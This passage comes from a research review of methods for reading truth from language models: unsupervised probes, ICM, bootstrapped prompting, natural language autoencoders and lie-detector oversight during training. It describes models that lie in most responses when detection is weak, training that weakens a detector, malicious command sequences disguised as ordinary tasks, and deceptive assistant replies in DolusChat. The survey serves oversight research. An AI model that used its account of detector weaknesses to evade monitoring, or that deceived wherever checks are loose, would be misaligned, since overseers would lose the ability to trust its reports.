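When Canavan and colleagues trained CCS and PCA only on wrong maths solutions, both did about as well as with balanced data, or better. Both did much worse when trained only on correct solutions. The result with wrong solutions is surprising because imbalance impaired CCS in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*.

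The test's measure of success may explain part of this. It scored probes on how well they ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones, and subtracting the same amount from every difference doesn't change the ranking. Imbalance can therefore lower the score only by making the truth direction harder to find.

PCA might still find the truth direction from wrong solutions alone if some look more wrong than others. Suppose the difference between "Yes" and "No" along that direction is −3 for a blatant mistake and −1 for a subtle one. Subtracting the average of −2 leaves −1 and +1, which still vary along the truth direction. If correct solutions all look about equally right, with differences close to +2, subtracting the average leaves almost no variation along it. This would explain why only the all-correct sets caused trouble, but Canavan and colleagues did not test it.

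The test on malicious commands is closer to a real oversight task. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands, mostly written by GPT-4o mini. The malicious sequences appeared to carry out an assigned task while downloading and running a dummy malware file. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of each training set.

With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75 AUROC, reaching 0.87 on the 70B model. It was trained on comparisons of numbers instead of these examples, so the share of safe examples could not affect it. On the 8B model, it reached only 0.67, while CCS trained on balanced data reached 0.75.

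These scores may overstate how well the methods detected malice. To keep the agent safe, the system that produced the data sometimes replaced a suspicious command with one from a weaker model. At least one such command appeared in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that recognized only the weaker model's commands would score 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79. This shortcut could therefore fully account for a score of 0.75, but not for one of 0.87.

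Scores were already low with balanced training data. In a post about the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to distracting features such as answer length. But they report in the paper that safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so some other feature probably matters more.

### Questions without a correct answer

A useful probe should give uncertain scores when there is no fact to know. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, for example about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, correct solutions would score very high, incorrect ones very low, and political claims in between.

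They measured this by relative confidence, the share of the variance in all the scores that comes from variation among the maths scores:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

*G* is the set of maths scores, *P* is the set of political scores, and μ is the average of each set. The table shows four invented cases.

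| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| −2, 2 | −1, 1 | 0.80 |
| −2, 2 | −2, 2 | 0.50 |
| −2, 2 | 6, 6 | 0.18 |

Some methods ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 0.6. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means the political scores are spread 82% as widely as the maths scores, so a supervisor could hardly tell from such scores whether a question is settled or open.

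The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated the maths from the politics, as in the table's last row. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting ranked the maths well but classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Overconfidence in CCS is unsurprising because its confidence loss penalizes uncertain scores on every training pair, including pairs with no correct answer. The supervised ceiling did better, but its training labels identified the political claims and gave them a target of 0.5.

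Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic and made it easy to sort examples by their source. A hard research question doesn't differ so obviously from one the model can answer. Still, the result is a problem for Burns, who proposed separating a model's beliefs from human opinion by looking for confident scores on questions beyond human ability, because that test would be much less informative if the probe were also confident where there is nothing to know.

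### Adding a labelled loss

One remedy is to train a single probe on both sets, using the CCS loss on the hard set and the logistic regression loss on the easy set:

$$L = L_{\text{CCS}}(\text{hard}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{supervised}}(\text{easy})$$

λ sets how much the labels count. The unlabelled examples should pick out features that are prominent in the task. The labels should exclude those unrelated to truth, and they also set the sign. Suppose political leaning has a CCS loss of 0.03 on the hard set and truth has a loss of 0.05. CCS alone would select political leaning. On the number comparisons, truth has a supervised loss of 0.20, while political leaning does no better than scoring everything 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. With λ = 1, the combined loss is 0.25 for truth and 0.72 for political leaning, so the combined method selects truth.

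This works only if truth lies along a similar direction in both sets. The combined loss did not stop the probe from tracking political leaning. When most commands were safe, adding unlabelled examples from the actual task made the probe worse. It scored 0.75 or less, compared with 0.87 on the 70B model when trained on the easy labels alone.

EleutherAI's earlier attempt to combine labels with consistency, VINC-S, also gained little. EleutherAI found the label term somewhat useful, but no better than the term that rewards high variance, and perhaps slightly worse.

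### Pooling many probes

The other remedy is an ensemble, which adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes. The probes are either random or the leading PCA components of the differences within contrast pairs. The hope is that truth is among the prominent features even when it is not the most prominent. Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of weighting the probes.

Consensus weighting adds probes to an ensemble one at a time. Each new probe labels the training set and gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half the examples, and −1 otherwise. For example, a probe that agrees on 30% of the examples gets −1, which reverses its answers and raises the agreement to 70%. This stops probes with opposite signs from cancelling out. But it doesn't favour probes that track truth, and if many of them track political leaning, the consensus probably will too.

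The alternative uses the labelled easy set. Each probe gets a weight based on its AUROC there, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1:

$$\text{weight} \propto e^{(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)/0.1}$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 gets a weight of about 90 before rescaling, compared with 1 for a probe at chance. But in an ensemble of 256 probes where all the others are at chance, the good probe has only 90/345 = 26% of the total weight. Its influence on the final score also depends on how widely its scores vary. Canavan and colleagues tried rescaling every probe's scores to the same variance, but this worsened performance on the problems with a professor's answer.

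Only ensembles of PCA probes avoided following political leaning on the PolitiFact statements. They did not avoid following toxicity, and the PCA ensemble weighted by easy-task performance ranked the maths solutions relatively poorly in the test with political claims. A supervisor without labels for the hard task could not have known in advance where the ensemble would help.

The study did not test several possible remedies, including fine-tuning, weak-to-strong methods, in which a weaker model's labels train a stronger one, and consistency rules more sophisticated than those behind CCS and bootstrapping. Canavan and colleagues suggest another, using a rough classifier to rebalance a lopsided training set, though a misleading feature could fool that classifier as well. They also did not test a model that deliberately interferes with the probe. Their easy-to-hard results depend on a single,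 very narrow easy set of "larger than" statements. In *How High Is 0.6?*, published probes trained on the same statements did badly on "smaller than" ones. However, broadening the easy set with more datasets made little difference in preliminary tests.

### Using unlabelled pairs to clean a labelled probe

A method can also use labels and unlabelled pairs for different purposes instead of combining them in the same loss. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to find a direction and unlabelled pairs to decide what to remove from it.

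When models were asked whether a proposed answer was correct, a difference-in-means probe fitted to their activations just before the reply reached an AUROC of 0.815. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.650 when the question was changed to ask whether the same answers were *incorrect*.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose one activation represents the model's judgement (+1 for correct, −1 for incorrect) and another represents the reply it is about to give (+1 for "Yes", −1 for "No"). Under the ordinary question the two always match, so a probe might learn the weights (1, 1.5). The negated question reverses the probe's verdicts, because a correct answer now produces (1, −1) and scores −0.5, while an incorrect one produces (−1, 1) and scores +0.5.

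To find the activation responsible, Jang and colleagues give the model the same input under two instructions and subtract one list of activations from the other. In the example, the difference is (0, 2) for a correct answer and (0, −2) for an incorrect one. The judgement cancels out and only the reply remains. No label is necessary, because the input is the same in both cases. They collect the directions along which such differences vary most (typically about eight) as the columns of a matrix *E* and remove them from the probe's weights:

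$$w' = (I - EE^{\top})\,w$$

This turns (1, 1.5) into (1, 0), which gives the right answer under both questions. On the real models, it raised the AUROC under the negated question from 0.650 to 0.802, almost as high as the 0.805 of a probe trained with labels for that question. It raised the AUROC for judging whether a response was safe from 0.480 to 0.891.

The method's main advantage is that it needs fewer labels, since a supervised probe trained under two reply formats did about as well. Jang and colleagues also fitted the original probe on labelled questions from the same datasets, so they did not test generalisation from easy questions to hard ones. The subtraction reveals only features that change with the instruction. A statement's political leaning is the same under both instructions, so the method would not remove it.

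### Which should train and which should check

Christiano left open whether to train a probe on labels and check it with consistency, or the reverse. But he warned that a method that needs labels to perform well is probably overfitting, which is a reason to keep some labels out of training.

Researchers can train a probe on consistency and then check it on easy questions with labels. This check suits unsupervised probes, whose scores on easy questions predicted their scores on hard ones fairly well in the quirky models. However, it can miss a serious failure, such as the reversed readings on rivals in Jayabahu's game.

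The check can also fail because the labelled examples are a different kind of text from the model's own answers. *Circe* (2026) reports a test of ITI, a supervised method whose probes are trained on ready-made answers to TruthfulQA questions. When Llama 3 8B wrote its own answers to questions from that benchmark, the probes were close to chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Across four benchmarks, ITI and another supervised method scored between 0.46 and 0.58 AUROC. Three methods that used internal signals without labels were more consistent, scoring above 0.55 on every benchmark, but 0.55 is only slightly better than chance (0.5).

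The opposite arrangement is to train a probe on labels and use consistency to check it on questions nobody can label. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) developed this kind of check for a model's answers, using questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way even if nobody knows them. For example, a team's chance of surviving the group stage of the World Cup can't be lower than its chance of winning the tournament. If a model's forecasts break this rule, at least one is wrong, although the check does not show which.

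Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling should not change who is winning. In a sample of 200,000 positions, the program's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. For the strongest version they tested with a deliberate search for failures, the search found up to nine times as many as random sampling. A supervisor who checks only random examples could therefore miss many of the worst inconsistencies.

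Such a check gives a minimum error rate for a probe but no maximum, so it is more useful when the probe fails. If a probe marks both a statement and its negation as true in 8% of pairs, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 4% of all its answers are wrong. But the Banana probe never breaks the negation rule and still gets half its answers wrong, and a human simulator could also pass. Burns therefore doubted that finding a supervised probe to be consistent would add much information.

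A consistency check is also of little use if the probe was trained on the rule being checked, as CCS was with negation. Checking CCS with conjunctions would be more informative, provided the researcher has not already used them to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true".

### Failures that nobody would notice

People can find an ordinary classifier's mistakes by comparing its answers with the correct ones, but unsupervised methods are most useful where nobody has those answers. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a probe meant to detect AIs breaking the law in ways people would not notice. The probe could do well on every standard benchmark and then fail in use without visible signs until the damage was done.

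The measurements that remain available might not help, because a probe that follows political leaning can still have a low CCS loss and confident scores. Comparing several methods would not have exposed the failure on the PolitiFact statements either, because nearly all the methods followed the same feature. Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods on datasets that have known answers and reproduce the expected difficulties, though they acknowledge that real tasks may bring difficulties nobody anticipated.

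*Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* describes a small public contest from April 2026 that shows how such a failure looks to the people using a model, though it involved prompts instead of probes. The organizer invited people who knew no Ancient Greek to get Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a textbook exercise correctly. The model tended to get some accents wrong, although it placed them all correctly when it translated the same passage back from English. None of the roughly 20 entries that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Participants typically told the model to check its work, or to produce many answers and choose the best, and the organizer's impression was that this made the results worse on average. The model rarely checked the accents, and the participants did not know that accents were the problem.

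## Unsupervised methods that do not search for a truth direction

CCS and contrast-pair PCA search a model's activations for a direction that represents truth, but sometimes find another feature instead. Some other unsupervised methods don't search for a direction. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) and bootstrapped few-shot prompting use the model's ordinary outputs to label a dataset, and natural language autoencoders turn activations into readable text.

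### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced ICM in June 2025. ICM searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. For example, if a prompt lists twenty maths solutions, each correctly labelled "True" or "False", a pretrained model can often predict the label of a twenty-first because it is good at continuing patterns. If the labels were random, there would be no pattern to continue.

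ICM scores a labelled dataset *D* by

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example and $y_i$ is its label. The sum is called mutual predictability. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem that are both marked true, and α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to contradictions.

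The paper illustrates the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The table adds invented probabilities for these claims. Each contradictory pair counts twice, once in each order.

| Claims marked true | Probability of each label, given the others | Sum of logs | Contradictions | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 50 |
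|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| Lying and hacking are more harmless | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 | −71.3 |
| Honesty and hacking are more harmless | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 | −240.8 |
| All four | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |

With α = 1, the correct labels score best. The second row reverses every label. CCS could not distinguish this labeling from the correct one, but ICM can, because the model already associates the word "True" with true claims, which makes the reversed labels less predictable.

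Marking everything true is highly predictable too. The penalty for contradictions rules it out when α is 1, but the researchers start with α = 50, which makes contradictions very cheap. They found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly:

1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers more probable, given the current labels.
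3. If two labels now contradict each other, try the consistent alternatives for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the overall score rises. If it falls by Δ, keep the change anyway with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" *T* declines over time.
5. Repeat from step 2, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

Accepting some changes for the worse helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. With the paper's settings, the search accepts a fall of 2 points 82% of the time at the first step and 21% after 1,000 steps. Bad starting labels do limited damage because the search can revise them. When the researchers made all the initial labels wrong on TruthfulQA, final accuracy dropped only moderately.

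The last stage is to fine-tune the pretrained model on the labels it has produced.

### Results by task

The researchers compared ICM's labels with correct labels on three tasks and with crowdworkers' labels on Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. They also tried labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model. The table gives the test accuracy of Llama models with each set of labels.

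| Task | ICM | Correct labels | Crowd labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | 77.0% |

On the first three tasks, ICM beat CCS by 10 to 28 points. The blog task comes closest to the problem of scalable oversight, because people answered only about 60% of the questions correctly.

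*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the consistency rule ICM used for TruthfulQA relied on the correct answers. The rule required two replies to the same question to receive the same label if both were right or both were wrong. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all count as wrong answers. Under the rule, a model that labels London wrong must also label the other three wrong. This leak probably doesn't explain the whole TruthfulQA result, since removing the rule made ICM only moderately worse.

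Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A supervisor without labels would not know when to stop the search. The original team, however, reports that one of its members replicated the findings with separate code on a different model.

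The method also worked at a larger scale. The researchers used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-grade human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

ICM can't find a concept that the model has no reason to apply. Researchers showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model could surely detect the word "sun", but nothing in the task connected the word with quality.

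### Why coherent misconceptions could score well

Nothing in ICM's score refers to truth. It rewards any pattern that the model can recognize from the labels, and "what most people would say" is such a pattern. Consider four statements:

| Statement | Correct label | Label from someone who believes the myths |
|---|---|---|
| Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | False | True |
| People use only 10% of their brains | False | True |
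| Paris is in France | True | True |
| Spiders are mammals | False | False |

If a prompt labels the brain myth true and the claim about spiders false, a good predictor might pick up the pattern that labels follow popular belief and predict "True" for the knuckle myth. The labels in the right-hand column therefore make each other easier to predict, much as the correct labels do. As with CCS, checking for contradictions would not rule out consistent misconceptions. The method selects the column that the model predicts more confidently. If that column contains the misconceptions, fine-tuning will teach the model to repeat them.

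The TruthfulQA result is mildly reassuring because the benchmark's questions invite misconceptions. But many online articles debunk famous myths, which probably makes the correct labels for these questions easier to predict. No such articles exist for errors that nobody has noticed. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason not to expect their own simple methods to recover superhuman knowledge, and the same reason applies to ICM.

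### Bootstrapped few-shot prompting

Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM apart to see which components mattered. One of the resulting methods, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, works as follows:

1. Ask the model to label a random set of examples without any worked examples in the prompt.
2. Put some of these predictions, half "True" and half "False", into a prompt as worked examples, and have the model label another random set.
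3. Repeat with more examples in the prompt, for instance 8 in one round and 128 in the next.

Even worked examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct labels, depending on the dataset. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, but the examples still show the model the task and the answer format. On the maths solutions, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones, so correct labels improved accuracy there. Bootstrapping combined with a consistency rule closed 83–100% of the gap across the datasets.

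The method probably gets close to ICM because it indirectly optimizes nearly the same objective. When the model labels a new example after reading its earlier predictions, it tends to choose a label that fits them, which often raises mutual predictability. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a formal proposition that simple bootstrapping approximately maximizes a closely related measure. That measure scores how well each label can be predicted from only the labels before it, whereas ICM uses all the others.

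Bootstrapping takes much less compute than ICM. Each time ICM tries a new label, it recalculates the probability of every label already in the set. Labelling *n* examples therefore takes at least about *n*²/2 runs of the model, or roughly 33,000 for 256 examples. Three rounds of bootstrapping on 256 examples take 768 runs. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues therefore chose bootstrapping over ICM for their stress tests.

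Both methods' match with correct labels may not hold with more data. The original experiments used about 2,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by around 10 percentage points, while the unsupervised methods they tested improved less, did not improve or fell to near chance. They did not run ICM at this size. They argue that a model can learn something new from a large set of correct labels, whereas unsupervised methods can only bring out what it has already learned.

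### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in words. Anthropic, which develops Claude, introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives the activations from one token at one layer and writes a short explanation. The reconstructor predicts the original activations from that explanation alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, which stays unchanged.

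Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense. Researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which describe what a model might be processing at a given point in a text. After that, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions:

$$\text{reward} = -\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the original list of activations and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. No step uses truth labels or requires anyone to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply, which led the team to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

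Researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained. If always guessing the average activations gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The fraction evaluates the explanation as a whole. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that this measure has to substitute for a check on accuracy because nobody knows what the activations encode.

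### How far to trust the explanations

Individual claims in the explanations are often wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text stating that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names. Across four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of claims. Some of the unsupported claims may still describe the model's processing correctly, since the test compared them only with the text.

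The same explanations were still informative, since a separate model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true.

Rewarding explanations for how well they reconstruct activations does little to discourage invented details. Lek and colleagues illustrate one reason with activations that are equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out two possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the best reconstruction still has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no explanation. Guessing "left" or "right" at random also gives an average error of 2 (0 if correct, 4 if not), so the true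 but less specific explanation earns no more reward than the guess. Lek and colleagues instead rewarded explanations for narrowing down the range of possible activations, which limited the growth of unsupported claims during training.

Accurate reconstruction is also possible without access to the model's reasoning. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested open models that had to answer maths problems immediately. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent explanations from the problem statements alone, and the best of ten invented explanations allowed reconstruction as accurate as the real one did. On the 123 easiest problems, the explanations looked like a coherent chain of reasoning for 16% of Gemma's correct answers and for one of 78 wrong answers. The models may have done little reasoning for an NLA to find, but a plausible account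 of a calculation is weak evidence that the calculation took place.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) distinguishes identifying a state from explaining what it does. An explanation can contain enough information to recover the activations and still be wrong about their role in producing the answer. Testing that role requires an intervention, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried on Opus 4.6. The model gave even numbers when asked for odd ones because its system prompt rewarded even numbers. They edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalized, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This supports the explanation, though the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not recur on the public version of the model.

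### Knowledge that the model does not state

NLAs are most relevant to truth probes when the activations contain something the model leaves out of its answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations at that answer referred to deception and incorrectness, while those just before it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis confirmed that the model had worked out 491 before it saw the tool's result.

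Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for unstated knowledge in the small model Qwen3-8B. They asked it to identify a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it answered more accurately from NLA explanations than from the text. They also gave it clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Some explanations of these cases contained phrases such as "mock license records". A detector for such phrases flagged only about 1% of explanations of honest transcripts. However, the results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs.

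The verbalizer is also a language model, so it could be adding its own knowledge to what it reads. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that verbalizers often do this, and that existing tests of them can be solved from the transcript alone. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that agents with activation-reading tools were no better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect the model's behaviour than agents that only read the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing found that more training does not always help. All their measures improved over the first 100 training steps, but some later declined even as reconstruction kept improving.

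The table compares these methods with unsupervised probes.

| Method | What it reads | Does it change the model? | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, contrast-pair PCA | Activations | No | A score for each statement |
| ICM | Output probabilities | Yes, when fine-tuned on the labels | Labels and a fine-tuned model |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Output probabilities | No, unless fine-tuning follows | Labels |
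| NLA | Activations | No, but it trains two copies | Free text |

ICM and bootstrapping can elicit knowledge that asking the model directly does not, as on the blog task. But if a model's output probabilities favour a false answer regardless of the examples in the prompt, both methods will produce that answer. They are therefore poorly suited to models that conceal knowledge. Probes and NLAs could still work on such models if the activations they read contain that knowledge.

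A linear probe can miss information that does not lie along a direction, but it has little capacity to invent anything. It also needs so little compute that it can run on every token, whereas an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each one it explains. An NLA's explanations can include a problem that nobody thought to ask about, but they might never cover whether a particular claim, such as "this code is safe", is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use these explanations to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means. A supervised or unsupervised probe could be one of those tests when the question is about truth.

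## Using truth readings to oversee model training

Developers can also use a probe's score during a model's training to decide which of its responses an expert should check. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, call their version Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). They designed it to stop RLHF from rewarding lies that reviewers don't notice.

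### From a score to a preference

SOLiD assumes two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a convincing lie to the truth, while expensive reviewers recognize the lie and prefer the truth. The procedure has four steps:

1. Expensive reviewers label a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive.
2. Developers train a lie detector on these labels. It is an ordinary supervised probe, a logistic regression on the activations of a middle layer at the end of the response.
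3. The probe scores all the other responses. Those above a cut-off go to an expensive reviewer and the rest go to a cheap one.
4. The reviewers' preferences train a reward model, and RLHF continues as usual.

Cundy and Gleave simulated the reviewers. A truthful response is worth 1, a lie that the probe misses is worth 2, and a lie that it flags is worth −1. When a reviewer compares a lie with the truth, the chance that the lie wins is

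$$P(\text{lie wins}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

where *R* is the value of each response. The lie wins 73% of the time if the probe misses it and 12% of the time if the probe flags it.

The responses came from DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples that Cundy and Gleave generated with commercial AI models. In one example, the assistant's instructions mention that an app recommended age-inappropriate content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. One response reports the incident, and the other denies that any incident occurred.

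If the probe flags a share *d* of lies, a lie earns an average reward of 2 − 3*d* and telling the truth earns 1, so honesty should earn more once the probe catches more than a third of lies. In practice the detection rate had to be far higher. Cundy and Gleave trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it lied in the great majority of its responses when the detection rate was below about 70%. With a 95% detection rate, one such model lied in 8% of its responses. Training a model against a detector can weaken the detector, so a detection rate measured before training may not hold afterwards. Cundy and Gleave recommend detection rates above 90%, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model, and a separate monitor that isn't used in training.

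### How much the experts have to review

The number of expensive reviews depends on how common lies are and on how often the probe raises false alarms:

$$\text{reviews} = \frac{n}{f} + N\,\big[d f + a(1 - f)\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of lies needed to train the probe, *f* the share of responses that are lies, *N* the number of responses to label, *d* the detection rate, and *a* the false-alarm rate (the share of honest responses that the probe flags). The first term covers the search for training examples. If one response in ten is a lie, reviewers must read about 3,000 responses to find 300 lies.

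The table uses 120,000 responses and a detection rate of 80%. The first three rows are Cundy and Gleave's cases, and the last applies their formula to rarer lies.

| Share of lies | Lies used for training | False-alarm rate | Reviews to find training lies | Lies flagged | Honest responses flagged | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 1% | 6,000 | 48,000 | 600 | 54,600 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 1% | 30,000 | 9,600 | 1,080 | 40,680 |
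| 10% | 300 | 5% | 3,000 | 9,600 | 5,400 | 18,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 5% | 30,000 | 960 | 5,940 | 36,900 |

The third row takes less than half as much work as the second, even though its probe is worse, because most of the work in the second row goes into finding lies to train on. When only 1% of responses are lies, that search again takes up most of the work, and just 14% of the flagged responses are lies.

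If the third row's 18,000 reviews were spent on randomly chosen responses, they would catch only 15% of lies. Lying would then be worth 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 1 = 1.55 on average, more than telling the truth. When the probe is used to select responses for review, lying is worth −0.4.

A variant, SOLiD-Defer, rejects every flagged response without a review. In the first row, this avoids 48,600 reviews and leaves only the 6,000 needed to train the probe. But it also penalizes honest responses that the probe flags by mistake.

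### Results up to 405 billion parameters

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SOLiD works better or worse on larger models, using five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. Either result was plausible, because probes usually read larger models more accurately, but a larger reward model can also learn the cheap reviewers' preference for undetected lies more precisely. The experiments had reinforcement learning move every model about equally far from its starting point, so that differences in this distance would not distort the comparison.

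The main measure was undetected deception, the share of a trained model's responses that were deceptive but that the probe did not flag. GPT-4o judged which responses were deceptive and agreed with human labels 86% of the time. With a detection rate of 99% during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest.

A probe with a 99% detection rate could still leave 14% of responses both deceptive and undetected because the two figures describe different responses and cut-offs. The 99% refers to lies already in the dataset, while the 14% refers to new responses that the model wrote after training. The researchers flagged these new responses only if the probe scored them above 0.999, a cut-off that caught only about 80% of the dataset's lies in Cundy and Gleave's study.

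The downward trend was robust when the detection rate was at least 80% but less certain at lower rates. The researchers could run only a few experiments on the 405-billion-parameter model.

Better probes can't explain much of the improvement, because the probes' AUROC was already above 0.98 at every size. At detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models did favor undetected lies more strongly, as the researchers had feared, but larger models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, which offset this effect. In a statistical analysis, the model's earlier deceptiveness and the reward model's preference for lies had effects of similar size on the final result. Some of the fall from 34% to 14% is therefore probably due to the larger models being more honest to start with. The study is good evidence that SOLiD still works as models grow, but weaker evidence that the oversight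 itself improves.

SOLiD-Defer did about as well as the full procedure, with 10–20% undetected deception at detection rates of 90% or more. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary tests, by contrast, deception had risen again at the highest detection rates, where false alarms were common.

### When the probe's training data do not match

These results depend on training the probe on the same kind of data as the language model. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained probes on two other datasets, the MASK benchmark and a set of 612 simple factual statements, then used these probes to label DolusChat. The table shows the share of honest DolusChat responses that each probe flagged when its cut-off was set to catch 90% of lies.

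| Probe's training data | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| Simple facts | 14% | – |

Models trained with the mismatched probes produced about as little undetected deception as the others, but false alarms from those probes create more work for reviewers. If 10% of 120,000 responses are lies, a probe that detects 90% of them flags 10,800 lies. It also flags 324 honest responses if its false-alarm rate is 0.3%, or 72,360 if the rate is 67%.

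A probe's accuracy also depends on which model wrote its training responses. Commercial models wrote the responses in DolusChat. At high detection rates, a probe trained on them flagged more than half of the truthful responses written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training the probe on Llama's own responses largely fixed this.

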